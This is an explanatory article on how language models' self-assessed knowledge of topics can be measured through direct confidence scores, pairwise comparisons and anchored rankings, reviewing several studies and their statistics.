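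Elo and Bradley-Terry use the same probabilities but measure strength in different units, and doubling an item's Bradley-Terry strength adds about 120 Elo points. Bradley-Terry fits all the results at once, while Elo ratings depend on the order in which the results come in. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) therefore uses Bradley-Terry alongside Elo. A third method, TrueSkill, gives each item a bell curve of possible ratings instead of a single rating and narrows the curve as results accumulate.

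All three methods give an order and relative distances, but not an absolute level. Shrivastava and colleagues rescaled the ratings so that the lowest became 0 and the highest became 1. On that scale, a model's highest-rated topic always gets a 1, even if the model answers most questions about it wrongly.

### Circles, order effects and ties

A model may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No ranking can agree with all three choices, and the aggregation methods deal with them differently. Bradley-Terry gives the three topics equal strengths. Elo's ratings depend on the order in which it processes the results. If every topic starts at 1,000 and K is 400, the order above gives B a final rating of 1,104, C 1,075 and A 821. Starting with a different comparison puts a different topic on top. Shrivastava and colleagues went through the results more than once for some question sets to stabilize the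 ratings.

Counting circles, in which a model picks A over B, B over C and C over A, is an easy way to check its answers. Fifteen topics form 455 groups of three. The three choices within a group can come out in eight ways, two of which are circular, so a model that chose at random would produce about 114 circles. A count near 114 would mean that the ranking is mostly noise. A low count would show only that the choices are consistent with each other. They could still be wrong, and they might reflect how famous the topics are more than what this particular model knows, which a later section examines.

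The order in which the prompt lists the two items can also affect the model's choice. Suppose a model chooses the French Revolution 70% of the time when it is listed first, and photosynthesis 60% of the time when that is listed first. If order had no effect, the two figures would add up to 100%, but they add up to 130%. *Who can we trust?* (2026) describes this as a known inconsistency when language models make comparisons.

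Two studies give an idea of how much the order of the questions affects a model's choice. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4.1-mini chose the first of two questions 55% of the time, which they consider a minor effect. But a nearly even split can hide many choices that would change if the order were swapped, because a model might lean towards the first question in some pairs and the second in others. Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026), in *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, asked six open models which of two medical exam questions people would find harder, then asked again with the questions swapped. Depending on the model and exam, 14 to 31% of the choices changed.

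Xiong and colleagues found that reversals did not decline steadily as the difference in difficulty between the two questions grew. Consistency was also a poor guide to accuracy. On one of the exams, Gemma 3 27B made the same choice in both orders for 82% of pairs, but it was only 53% accurate, and guessing would give 50%.

If a model knows two topics equally well, neither is the right answer when it is asked which it knows better. Shrivastava and colleagues' prompt didn't allow ties, and they suggest studying ties in future work. When a prompt does allow ties, a common solution is to count each tie as half a win for both items. Xiong and colleagues also counted a choice as a tie if it changed when they swapped the questions.

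### How many comparisons are enough?

Comparing every pair of *n* topics takes n(n − 1)/2 questions, which is 105 for 15 topics and 499,500 for 1,000. Asking about each pair in both orders doubles these figures, whereas direct scores need only one question per topic.

A sorting procedure uses earlier results to decide what to compare next, and needs roughly n × log₂ n comparisons to sort n topics, or about 10,000 for 1,000 topics. One mistaken choice can put a topic in the wrong part of the list, because the procedure relies on each result to place it. A Swiss-style tournament, another idea from chess, depends less on any single result. *SABER-Math* (2026), a test of search systems for mathematics, pairs candidates at random in the first round and then matches those with similar numbers of wins. Its 20 rounds would also require 10,000 comparisons for 1,000 topics.

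Choosing the pairs at random can be enough. Most of the models in Xiong and colleagues' study got about 95% of the way to their final result with 10 to 15 comparisons per question, although the full design had at least 40. They cite two large reviews of human comparative judgement with similar numbers. More comparisons barely helped a model whose choices were poor. Gemma 3's correlation with the true difficulty of one exam's questions rose only from 0.158 with five comparisons per question to 0.174 with 40.

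With 15 topics there are only 105 pairs, so it makes sense to compare them all. Counting each topic's wins then gives the same order as Bradley-Terry. Adding a sixteenth topic later would take another 15 comparisons, or fewer with anchored ranking, which compares a new topic only with reference items that experts have already rated.

### Comparing answers

Shrivastava and colleagues tested five models in use in 2024 on 250 questions from each of 14 multiple-choice sets. Eight sets came from MMLU, on subjects from abstract algebra to US foreign policy. The others included graduate-level science, medical exams and everyday common sense. The researchers started from their earlier finding that direct scores cluster. In that work, GPT-4 had given half of all questions across 12 datasets a confidence score of 0.9.

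The researchers compared three methods. For a direct score, the model answered a question and rated its confidence from 0 to 1 in the same reply. For self-consistency, the researchers sampled 15 replies to the same prompt and combined them into one answer and one score. For comparisons, the model first answered every question. The researchers then showed it pairs of questions with its own answers and asked which it was more confident it had answered correctly. For each question, they drew up to 15 others at random from the same set to compare it with.

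The main measure was the area under the selective accuracy curve, or AUC. It is the average of a model's accuracy on its most confident answer, its two most confident answers, and so on up to the full set. Suppose a model gets three of five questions right. If it is most confident in the three right answers, the accuracies are 100, 100, 100, 75 and 60%, and the average is 87%. If it is most confident in the two wrong answers, the average is 29%. A model also gets a higher AUC by answering more questions correctly, so AUC differs from AUROC.

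| Model | Direct score | Self-consistency | Comparison | Gain over direct score | Gain over self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 76.2 | 77.4 | 82.3 | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| GPT-4 | 78.2 | 81.3 | 82.3 | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78.7 | 81.1 | 81.9 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 84.0 | 85.4 | 87.2 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.3 | 86.5 | 86.4 | 1.1 | −0.1 |

On average, comparisons raised the AUC by 3.5 points over direct scores and 1.7 over self-consistency. These figures use the best aggregation method for each model, which slightly favours comparisons, but TrueSkill alone gives average gains of 3.5 and 1.6 points.

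It is fairer to test comparisons against self-consistency than against direct scores, because both methods take many calls to the model and a direct score takes only one. Self-consistency also looks better on AUROC, where it was ahead of comparisons for GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude, and slightly behind for Gemini. Only Llama showed a large advantage for comparisons, at 0.856 against 0.774. The results may differ because self-consistency can change the model's answers as well as its confidence, and AUC is sensitive to both.

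Pairwise comparisons had a higher AUROC than direct scores for all five models, with an average of 0.753 against 0.645. Llama gained the most because its direct scores were poor, with an AUROC of only 0.575. Claude's direct scores were better, which left less room for improvement.

The gains also depended on the subject. Llama's AUC on college chemistry rose from 58.5 with direct scores to 75.1 with comparisons. On the commonsense sets, self-consistency usually did better than comparisons. For CommonsenseQA, it gave Llama an AUC of 92.0, while comparisons gave 87.0. Making more comparisons helped. With GPT-4o, their lead over self-consistency grew from 0.9 points with five calls per question to 1.8 with ten, but 15 calls brought no further gain. With Llama, the lead was still growing at 15 calls.

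Asking GPT-4o to explain its choices didn't help. Its average AUC fell slightly, from 87.2 to 86.8, and the researchers found that it sometimes invented evidence and became confident in both answers. However, their prompt asked for the choice before the reasons, so the explanation couldn't have guided the choice. The test therefore doesn't show whether a model would choose better if it reasoned first.

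### Comparing questions without answers

In the study's closest test to judging topics, GPT-4o saw two questions without its answers and picked the more difficult one. The average AUC was 81.9, down from 87.2 when it could see its answers and 2.1 points lower than with direct scores. A model that compares its familiarity with the French Revolution and photosynthesis has no answers to inspect either, so 81.9 is the better guide to how well comparisons might work for topics.

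This doesn't mean scores would work better for topics, because GPT-4o gave its direct scores together with its answers and would lose that help too if it were scoring a topic. The study didn't have GPT-4o score the questions without answering them, which would have been a fair test. The wording also changed, from which answer the model was more confident about to which question was more difficult. A model might call a question difficult because people find it hard, even if the model can answer it.

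Steyvers and colleagues come closer to the missing test. They gave GPT-4.1-mini pairs of questions and had it choose the one it was more confident about before it answered either. In a separate task, the model answered single questions and rated its confidence in each answer from 0 to 1. The table below shows the AUROC for the scores and, for the comparisons, how often the model chose the question it went on to answer correctly, counting only pairs where it got exactly one right. Chance is 0.5 for both measures.

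| Questions | Scores | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (college-level subjects) | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| MetaMedQA (medical cases) | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| LegalBench (legal reasoning) | 0.58 | 0.70 |

Comparisons did better on four of the six sets, even though the model had no answers to look at. The test may favour comparisons slightly, because the researchers used only pairs in which the model's repeated answers were more consistent for one question than for the other. On TruthfulQA, the model's choices were slightly worse than chance, which could be because a model is likely to be confident about widespread misconceptions. This failure is awkward for students, because popular myths are hard to spot without help.

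Steyvers and colleagues also found that training the model to give better scores didn't improve its comparisons, and training it on comparisons didn't improve its scores. They conclude that the model learns the two as separate skills. If so, a model that gives good scores won't necessarily make good comparisons. Training on both tasks together improved both in GPT-4.1-mini. In Llama 3.1 70B, joint training improved the scores, but the comparisons were worse than after training on comparisons alone.

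### Format, effort and the choice of model

In Xiong and colleagues' medical study, models judged how hard exam questions would be for people, rather than assessing their own knowledge. The study is still useful for comparing the two formats because the actual difficulty of each question is known from real exam results. The questions came from the US licensing exams for doctors (USMLE) and physician assistants (PANCE). Each model rated every question's difficulty from 0 to 100 and also compared each question with at least 40 others.

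Comparisons matched the real order of difficulty better than ratings did in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and exam. For the best model, Gemma 4 31B, the Spearman correlation on the doctors' exam was 0.424 with comparisons and 0.349 with ratings. On the other exam, it was 0.439 with comparisons and 0.411 with ratings. Xiong and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Raina and Gales in which ChatGPT-3.5 judged reading questions, with a correlation of 0.404 for comparisons and 0.183 for ratings.

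Some of the advantage of comparisons probably comes from asking the model more often. In the medical study, each question received one rating, while the comparisons took about 40 calls per question. With only five comparisons per question, Gemma 4's correlation was still better than with ratings on the doctors' exam (0.384), but slightly worse on the other exam (0.402). Besides format, the prompts differed in the role they gave the model, which was an experienced question writer for the ratings and someone sitting the exam for the comparisons.

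The choice of model can matter as much as the format. Claude Opus 5, rating each question once, reached correlations of 0.443 and 0.488 on held-out test questions. The best open model's comparisons, combined with simple features such as question length, reached 0.425 and 0.450 on the same questions. In a record-matching experiment in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), sorting by comparison found 0.7% of the true matches at 99% precision, while direct scores from a much stronger model found 3.1%.

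### From questions to subjects

Comparing individual questions could also produce a topic ranking. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) tests this approach on 37 programming languages. The Dunning-Kruger effect is the tendency of people with little skill to overestimate it. Six models, from the small Mistral 7B to GPT-4o and o1, answered between 90 and 1,000 multiple-choice questions for each language and gave each answer a confidence score from 0 to 1. They also saw pairs of questions without answers and chose the one they were more confident about, with about five comparisons per question.

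The researchers averaged the scores over all the questions about a language to estimate how well each model thought it knew that language. They made a second estimate by turning the comparisons into Elo and TrueSkill ratings and averaging those. They compared both estimates with the share of questions the model answered correctly.

Models were most overconfident, by either estimate, in the languages they handled worst, typically rare ones such as COBOL, Prolog and Ceylon. They were better calibrated or even underconfident in Python and JavaScript. Weaker models also overestimated themselves more than stronger ones. The strongest models looked underconfident in the comparison ratings but not in the direct scores.

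The ratings can't really support that last finding. Elo only moves points from one question to another, so the average rating stays at 1,000 however confident the model is. The researchers then rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 100. If the ratings are spread evenly around the middle, the average will be about 50 for every model. A model that answers 90% of questions correctly will then look underconfident, and one that answers 30% correctly will look overconfident, whatever choices they made in the comparisons. Direct scores can produce a similar pattern if a model gives nearly every question a 0.9, because its overconfidence will then be greatest where its accuracy is lowest.

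The paper's summary statistics raise further doubts. The paper reports the same correlation, 0.775, and the same p-value across 37 languages as across six models, which can't be right with such different sample sizes. The correlation is also positive, which means that overestimation rises with accuracy, but the paper's main finding is that overestimation falls as accuracy rises.

The averaged ratings could still show whether a model ranks the languages correctly, since the ranking doesn't depend on the ratings' overall level. For judging topics, the most useful result would be how closely each method's ranking of the 37 languages matches their ranking by accuracy. The paper doesn't report this, but the researchers have released their questions and the models' predictions, so others could calculate it.

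## What happened when models ranked topics and experts rated them?

Deshpande and colleagues tested directly whether models' assessments of whole topics match what experts think the models know. On 15 topics, the models' rankings agreed with the expert ratings better than the models' confidence scores did. Anchored rankings, which place each document among others that experts have already rated, agreed best. The strength of the agreement is uncertain because there were so few topics, and the experts estimated the models' knowledge rather than measured it.

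### Three methods on 15 topics

Anura Deshpande of the University of Southern California and five co-authors had a talk in the main track of FLAIRS, the Florida AI Research Society's international conference, on 19 May 2026. They were concerned about education, where users may not recognise a model's errors. People's rankings and A/B choices are more reliable than their scores, so the researchers expected the same of language models.

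The researchers collected direct confidence scores, overall rankings and anchored rankings from several models, using several representations of the documents. They compared these with expert ratings and with the number of search results on Bing, Google and Wikipedia.

Anchored rankings matched the expert ratings most closely, with Spearman correlations between 0.74 and 1.0 depending on the model and the document representation. Overall rankings came second and confidence scores third, but their correlations were also generally positive and relatively high. Search counts matched the ratings less well, and how well varied from case to case. The study's abstract gives figures only for anchored rankings, so it is unclear how much better they did than the other methods.

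The abstract also doesn't name the models or topics, or give the prompts, the number of experts and reference documents, or how the models compared documents. It doesn't explain what the document representations were, which could matter a lot. If a model is given only the title "The Hanseatic League", it has to rely on what it learned in training. With the full text, it might rate the document as familiar because the prose is easy to follow, or unfamiliar because it is full of rare names. Even if experts gave similar ratings, the agreement wouldn't show that the model could recall anything about the subject without the document.

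The missing model names also make it hard to tell whether stronger models would benefit as much from ranking. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* found that direct scores beat sorting at matching records, which suggests that sorting adds little when a strong model has already reasoned carefully about each case. But that task didn't involve self-assessment.

### Placing a document among seven references

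A simple way to do anchored ranking is to halve the list of reference documents at each step. Suppose experts have rated a model's knowledge of seven of these documents from 1 to 5, and a researcher wants to place a new document about the Hanseatic League, a medieval alliance of trading towns. The scores in this example are invented.

| Position | Reference document | Expert score |
|---|---|---|
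| 1 | Photosynthesis | 4.8 |
| 2 | The French Revolution | 4.5 |
| 3 | The Peace of Westphalia | 4.0 |
| 4 | Medieval crop rotation | 3.4 |
| 5 | The Danish Sound tolls | 2.6 |
| 6 | Estonian narrow-gauge railways | 1.8 |
| 7 | One village's parish registers | 1.2 |

The new document could go above all seven references, below them, or into one of the six gaps between them. That makes eight possible places, and each comparison halves the number:

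1. The researcher asks whether the model knows the Hanseatic League or crop rotation better. It chooses the Hanseatic League, leaving the four places above crop rotation.
2. The next comparison is with the French Revolution. The model chooses the French Revolution, leaving two places.
3. The last comparison is with the Peace of Westphalia. The model chooses the Peace of Westphalia, so the Hanseatic League goes between that and crop rotation.

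The new document's score is the average of its neighbours' scores, (4.0 + 3.4) / 2 = 3.7. A document at the top or bottom has only one neighbour, so the researcher could give it that neighbour's score.

At three comparisons per document, placing 1,000 documents would take 3,000 comparisons, whereas sorting them would take about 10,000. But seven references give only eight possible scores, so many documents would tie. Fifteen references would give 16 possible scores and require four comparisons per document.

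As with sorting, one mistake can have a large effect. Suppose the model wrongly chooses crop rotation in the first comparison and gets the next two right, choosing the Hanseatic League over the Estonian railways and the Sound tolls. The document ends up between crop rotation and the Sound tolls, with a score of 3.0 instead of 3.7. If the only mistake is in the second comparison, the document ends up between photosynthesis and the French Revolution, with a score of 4.65.

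A single wrong comparison always places the document just on the wrong side of that reference. Mistakes between two similar topics are probably the most common, and they cause the smallest errors. But a document that belongs above photosynthesis would drop to 3.0 if the model got the first comparison wrong.

If each choice has an 80% chance of being right, and mistakes are independent, all three will be right only 51% of the time. A safer method is to compare the new document with all seven references and count its wins. The Hanseatic League should win four times. One mistake would change that to three or five, moving the document by only one place. This takes seven questions per document, or 14 if the researcher asks each one in both orders.

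The choice of references matters too. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2026) studied a similar problem in tests that rank language models by having a judge model compare each one with a fixed "anchor" model. The best and worst models are common anchors but worked poorly, because nearly every other model loses to the best and beats the worst. A poor anchor could greatly reduce agreement with human rankings, and the choice of anchor mattered about as much as the choice of judge. Using several references spread over the range should reduce this problem. But if six of the seven were as well known as photosynthesis, almost every new topic would lose to all six, and the ranking would barely distinguish the new topics from one another.

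### How much can 15 topics show?

With 15 topics, a correlation of 0.74 means the model's rank for a topic typically differs from the experts' by about three places, compared with about six for a random order. Only about one random order in a thousand would reach 0.74, so the agreement is unlikely to be luck.

It is much less certain how strong the agreement would be on other topics. The abstract gives no margin of error, but a standard approximation provides a rough one. It converts the correlation to a value *z*, adds and subtracts a margin that depends on the number of topics, and converts the two results back:

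z = ½ ln((1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ))

95% margin = 1.96 / √(n − 3)

For ρ = 0.74 and n = 15, *z* is 0.95 and the margin is 0.57, which gives an interval of about 0.37 to 0.91. This interval is calculated from the published figure and is not a result of the study. The calculation treats the topics as a random sample and is valid only if the models placed all 15. If seven had served as references, the models would have placed only eight, and the interval would be 0.07 to 0.95.

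The lowest of several results was 0.74, and the lowest result is often partly bad luck, so typical agreement may be higher. Similarly, the highest result, 1.0, probably overstates agreement. Testing more models on the same 15 topics wouldn't settle how high agreement typically is, because those topics might be unusually easy or hard to rank.

Rankings may also have matched the experts better than direct scores did because the direct scores contained many ties. If a model gives three topics a 5 and the other 12 a 4, its correlation with an expert order that has no ties can't exceed 0.69, even if the three 5s go to the experts' top three. If it used all five scores equally often, the limit would be 0.98. A finer scale might therefore close much of the gap, and the models' actual scores would show how much the ties mattered.

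Ties aren't always a problem. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel and colleagues (2025) studied assessment tools that often gave several households the same score. When they broke the ties at random ten times for each tool, the resulting rankings all correlated above 0.98 with each other.

They also found that rankings can be unstable. They had small language models compare households in pairs, then repeated the process and compared the rankings. Rankings from different runs correlated only weakly for one model, and moderately for another on data about single adults. Small models judging households may be less consistent than larger ones judging their own knowledge, but repeating a topic ranking is an easy check. If a model's rankings differ between runs, a close match with experts in one run may be partly luck.

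### Do the references give anchored ranking an advantage?

Anchored ranking starts with expert scores for the references, and Deshpande and colleagues judged it by how well it agreed with expert scores. Overall rankings and direct scores started without any expert scores, so the comparison was uneven. How much the references helped depends on how the researchers used them.

If the reference scores served only to turn a document's place into a number, the advantage may be small. Suppose a model's choices all follow one order, which ranks the Hanseatic League as more familiar than tulip mania, the Dutch craze for tulip bulbs in the 1630s. The halving procedure compares both documents with the same references until it reaches one that lies between them in that order. The Hanseatic League wins that comparison and moves up, while tulip mania loses and moves down. If no reference lies between them,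 they tie.

Tulip mania can therefore never score higher than the Hanseatic League, whatever scores the experts gave the references. The references affect how high the new documents score but can't correct their order. To improve on an overall ranking, the model would have to make fewer mistakes comparing two documents than ordering a whole list. That could well happen, since sorting 15 topics in one reply means keeping track of many comparisons at once.

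The advantage could be much larger if the prompt included the references' scores. A model might then follow the pattern in the experts' scores, which were high for famous subjects and low for local history, without assessing its own knowledge. Counting the references among the 15 topics would also raise the correlation, because their scores are the experts' own.

Researchers could test this by giving the model the same references and scores when it makes an overall ranking. They could also leave the model out and give each new document the expert score of the reference closest to it in subject. If these scores matched the experts' ratings almost as well as anchored ranking does, anchored ranking would provide little evidence that models can judge their own familiarity with topics.

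### How good are the experts' estimates?

By the usual rule, random error in the expert ratings limits their expected correlation with any self-assessment to the square root of the ratings' reliability, which is the share of their variation that isn't noise. With a reliability of 0.8, even a perfect self-assessment would be expected to reach only about 0.89. A correlation near 1.0 would require very consistent experts, a good deal of luck, or references that raised the correlation. The abstract does not report how well the experts agreed with each other.

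It also doesn't state whether the experts rated each model separately. If they gave one set of ratings for all the models, those ratings could show which topics models generally know well, but not whether a particular model can recognise its own unusual strengths and gaps.

Knowing a subject may not be enough to judge what a model knows about it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports experiments in which people estimated how likely a model's answers were to be right. For each of 10 topics, the researchers compared participants who thought they could answer more than half of similar questions with those who didn't. For GPT-3.5, the more confident group scored slightly higher at telling right answers from wrong ones (AUROC of 0.600 against 0.579), but there was no good evidence that the difference was real. The groups' calibration errors were almost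 the same, at 0.289 and 0.292. Experiments with Google's PaLM 2 also showed no benefit from expertise.

Few of these participants were likely to be specialists. On a typical topic, they expected to answer only 30 to 45% of the questions correctly. The models are also old now. A historian who had graded hundreds of a current model's answers would be a much better judge. But the abstract doesn't describe the experts' experience with the models they rated, which may matter as much as their knowledge of the topics.

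Even good expert ratings leave room for a self-assessment to be wrong. Suppose a model's ranking has a correlation of 0.74 with the expert ratings, and the ratings have a correlation of 0.70 with the model's accuracy on test questions. The correlation between the ranking and accuracy must lie within these limits:

0.74 × 0.70 ± √((1 − 0.74²)(1 − 0.70²))

This gives a range from 0.04 to almost 1. At the low end, the ranking agrees with the experts mostly where the experts are wrong about the model. That could happen if the ranking and the experts' ratings both put the most famous topics first, which the next section examines. The direct way to find out is to ask the model questions on all 15 topics and grade the answers.

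Deshpande and colleagues conclude from the weaker results for search counts that web popularity is a noisy guide to what a model knows. This is plausible, but it also depends on the experts' ratings and the models' self-assessments being closer to the truth than the search counts. The Helmholtz Centre for Infection Research's *Web-Aligned Knowledge* takes the opposite approach, using Google counts to check how well models judge their own knowledge of bacterial species.

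### The case for anchored ranking

Anchored ranking works with any chatbot because it doesn't require access to word probabilities or the model's internal state. Placing 15 documents among seven references takes only 45 short questions. Experts have to rate only the references, and each new document can then get a score without further expert ratings.

A ranking is also easy to understand. A history teacher may not know what a confidence score of 4 out of 5 means, but can understand a topic's position below the Peace of Westphalia and above medieval crop rotation. If that position seems wrong, the teacher can check the comparisons that produced it.

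Unlike Elo and Bradley-Terry ratings, anchored scores also have an absolute level, so if every new topic is obscure, all of them can get low scores.

The experts' scores can go out of date when a new version of the model comes out, so researchers could replace them with the model's measured accuracy. With 20 questions on each of the seven reference topics, they would have 140 answers to grade. If the model got 80% right on the Peace of Westphalia and 60% on crop rotation, they would predict about 70% for a topic ranked between them. They could check that prediction by asking the model questions about the new topic, which they can't do with an expert's score of 3.7 out of 5.

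Deshpande and colleagues suggest using rankings to choose special prompts or workflows for topics that a model knows less well. A rough ranking might be enough for this. If a tutoring system added extra checks for the five lowest-ranked of 15 topics, a ranking with a correlation of 0.74 would typically include three or four of the five that experts rated lowest. Five topics chosen at random would include one or two.

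## Do models report their own knowledge or general fame?

When a model ranks topics by how well it knows them, it seems to rely mostly on a general sense of what is well known or difficult, which other models share. Researchers have also found weak signals specific to a single model, but models don't reliably put them into words. A ranking by fame can still be useful because models usually know famous things better, but it goes wrong where one model's knowledge differs from that of the others.

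### Two ways to produce the same ranking

Suppose a model ranks topics by how well it knows them, placing photosynthesis above the Hanseatic League and one village's parish registers last. It may somehow have checked what it could recall about each. Or it may have judged by fame, having learned from its training text that photosynthesis is a school subject and that few people read parish registers. Fame would give a good ranking even if the model had no access to its own knowledge, and a person who had never used the model could use it to produce the same list.

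Agreement with experts doesn't show whether models report their own knowledge or a topic's general fame. An expert estimating how well a model knows medieval crop rotation will probably consider how much people have written about it. The correlations of 0.74 and above that Deshpande and colleagues found are therefore to be expected under either explanation. Measured accuracy doesn't distinguish the two either, because models also answer more questions correctly on famous topics.

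A better test is to use famous topics that the model knows poorly, or obscure ones that it knows well. Another is to check whether a model's self-assessment predicts that model's results better than it predicts other models' results.

### Self-rankings of 400 people and things

Li and Shi tried the first approach with their recognition test, NameRank. It asks 36 models an open question about a person or thing, and the score is the share of models that answer with a specific, correct fact. The AI researcher Yann LeCun scores 1.00. Gold medallists at the International Mathematical Olympiad average 0.12, so about four of the 36 models recognise a typical medallist.

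Differences between the entities account for 56% of the variation in these verdicts, and differences between the models for 9%. The remaining 35% is partly chance but also includes each model's unusual strengths and gaps, which a shared fame signal can't predict.

For the self-report test, Li and Shi used 400 real entities and 30 invented ones, arranged in 3,350 pairs. They asked GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro which entity in each pair they knew more specific, verifiable facts about. The models could also answer that they knew both equally well or recognised neither. When Li and Shi repeated 335 pairs in the opposite order, the models gave the same answer 85 to 90% of the time. Li and Shi turned the choices into rankings using a version of the Bradley-Terry model that allows ties.

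The "known" and "unknown" labels in the table come from each model's own reply to the open question about that entity.

| Model | Correlation with NameRank | Chose the known entity | Chose the unknown entity | Recognised neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.61 | 74% | 12% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.53 | 63% | 14% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.57 | 72% | 9% | 16% |

The three rankings correlated with each other at about 0.90. But among the entities a model knew, its ranking barely correlated with its own scores on the open questions (−0.09 to 0.04). The rankings correlated much more strongly with the number of models that knew an entity (0.72 to 0.76) than with those models' scores on it (0.11 to 0.19). Li and Shi conclude that the models were reporting general fame.

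They also averaged the three rankings and report a correlation of 0.83 with NameRank, which is hard to reconcile with the rankings' separate correlations of about 0.57. Averaging helps when rankings contain different errors, but these three rankings were nearly the same. Since they correlate about 0.90 with each other, their average should correlate only about 0.59 with NameRank. The 0.83 may come from a different set of entities or another version of the score, so the separate figures are safer to rely on.

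### How strong is the case for fame?

The near-zero correlations, seemingly the most damaging result, depend on a poor measure of depth. Each model gave only one reply about each entity and was scored on how much of a reference text that reply covered. A text full of specific facts is harder to cover than a vague one, so a model could score lower on a person it knew better. Li and Shi acknowledge both problems and say that these scores don't measure how deeply a model knows different entities. Even a model with perfect self-knowledge might have shown a correlation near zero.

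The close agreement between the three leading models is also ambiguous. They learned from much the same text, so they probably know much the same things. Their rankings would then be similar even if each model reported its own knowledge accurately.

The pairs with one known and one unknown entity are more informative because the model only has to judge whether it knew something. The models chose the known entity 82 to 89% of the time, excluding ties and replies of "neither". Fame could explain much of this success, since the entity a model knows is usually the more famous one.

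In 109 of these comparisons, however, the unknown entity had the higher NameRank. A model going by fame alone should have chosen it, but the models chose it at most 9% of the time. GPT-5.5 chose the entity it knew in 65% of its cases, and the other two did in 36%. Otherwise, they mostly replied that they recognised neither.

This is some evidence that the models used more than fame. But the unknown entity counted as more famous with a lead of only 0.05, or about two of the 36 models. Some pairs may have been so close that a model judging by fame alone would also have declined to choose. There were also only 26, 14 and 69 comparisons for the three models. A stronger test would use hundreds of pairs with a large difference in fame.

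The models preferred an invented entity to a known one in only one of 684 comparisons. This fits either explanation, since an invented entity has no fame and the model has no knowledge of it. It is still reassuring for anyone using comparisons with these models. Their more common mistake was to answer that they recognised neither entity when they did know one.

### One scale of difficulty for 20 models

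Moran and Whiting used the second approach, which doesn't require a measure of how deeply a model knows something. They asked 20 models whether they could answer each of 421 to 1,000 questions from six tests, and compared the replies with the models' results. One test was SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. They removed the passages to turn it into a general knowledge test. The other tests covered academic subjects, law, mathematics and scientific programming.

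They first examined whether the models agreed about which questions were hard. Counting matching replies would be misleading, because some models say yes much more often than others. Suppose one model says it can answer 80 of 100 questions and another says it can answer 40. Their replies must differ on at least 40 questions. But if the second model's 40 are all among the first model's 80, both may rank the questions in the same order and just have different cutoffs for saying yes. If their rankings were unrelated, only about 32 of the 40 would overlap.

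Moran and Whiting's method therefore assumes that each model has a hidden level of confidence in every question and answers yes when that level is above the model's own cut-off. Moran and Whiting used the yes and no replies to estimate how strongly these levels were correlated between each pair of models. They then used factor analysis to find the smallest number of underlying scales that could produce these correlations. If one scale is enough, the models order the questions in much the same way.

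On SQuAD, a single scale accounted for about 55% of the variation in confidence, and the next accounted for far less. One scale also dominated on the academic and legal questions, though three or four had some effect. The mathematics and programming replies didn't fit the method's assumptions well, so the researchers treat those results as exploratory.

It can be reasonable for models to share a scale of what they say they can answer, because they also tended to get the same questions right. On SQuAD, one scale accounted for about 68% of the variation in which questions they got right. But the two scales matched mainly on questions that nearly all models got right or nearly all got wrong. The correlation between them was 0.59 over all the SQuAD questions, but 0.23 on questions where between 10 and 90% of models were right and between 10 and 90% said they could answer.

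### Does confidence show which model will do better?

Moran and Whiting then compared the models two at a time. If Claude predicts that it can answer a question and Gemini predicts that it can't, Claude should be more likely to get it right. They measured this with Kendall's tau, a correlation that is 0 when the difference in confidence is unrelated to the difference in results. Tau averaged 0.037 on SQuAD and 0.025 on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems.

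Even these small values can arise without self-knowledge. A model that is stronger overall and says yes more often will tend to score higher, even if it can't tell which questions it knows. When Moran and Whiting compared only models of similar accuracy, the relationship disappeared on every test except MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. There it appeared mainly when reasoning models were compared with other models, because the reasoning models often attempted the problem first.

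Another check was to shuffle the questions separately for each model, while keeping each confidence judgement with its result. This could pair Claude's reply to an easy question with Gemini's reply to a hard one, so a difference in confidence would often match a difference in results. The correlations were higher in the shuffled data than in the real data. Almost all the useful information in a model's confidence therefore seems to be about which questions are hard for models in general.

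The average judgement of all the models was also a better predictor of whether a model would be right than the model's own judgement. Moran and Whiting asked selected models the same confidence question 20 times and used the share of yes replies to predict whether they would be right. They compared this with the share of all the models that said yes. The group's judgement had a higher AUROC in six of seven tests. For Claude 3 Haiku on SQuAD, it was 0.750, compared with 0.622 for the model's own judgement. In the seventh test, the two were almost equal, at 0.630 for the group and 0.632 for the model.

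This is good evidence that yes-or-no replies don't reveal much about one model in particular, but it doesn't prove that a model lacks private information. The group includes stronger models, and averaging across them removes some of the errors that one model would repeat 20 times. The main experiment also allowed only one yes-or-no reply per question, so it would have missed small differences in confidence that a finer measure might detect.

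The models' reasoning also contained information that their yes-or-no replies left out. A simple program counted words such as "maybe" and "wait" in the text that a model wrote while judging its confidence, and measured the text's length. Using these and features of the question, the program predicted correctness better than the model's repeated judgements did on three of the six tests. On LegalBench, it reached an AUROC of 0.788, compared with 0.474 for Gemini Flash's own judgements.

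### Predicting accuracy by subject

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) asked 12 models to predict their own results in nine evaluations. Most of these test behaviour, such as whether a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects, but one, called Capability, measures how well the model does in different academic subjects. This makes the study more relevant to topic rankings, which also cover whole subjects, than tests of single facts are.

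For each question that asked a model for a prediction about "you", the researchers also asked about capable AI agents in general. If a model has useful knowledge of itself, the question about "you" should give the more accurate prediction. They also tested predictions made from other models' answers and results.

| What they used to predict a model's accuracy by subject | Average correlation |
|---|---|
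| The model's prediction for itself, from a description | 0.06 |
| Its prediction for AI agents in general, from a description | 0.10 |
| Its choices between two situations | 0.29 |
| Its prediction for itself, after seeing the test questions | 0.43 |
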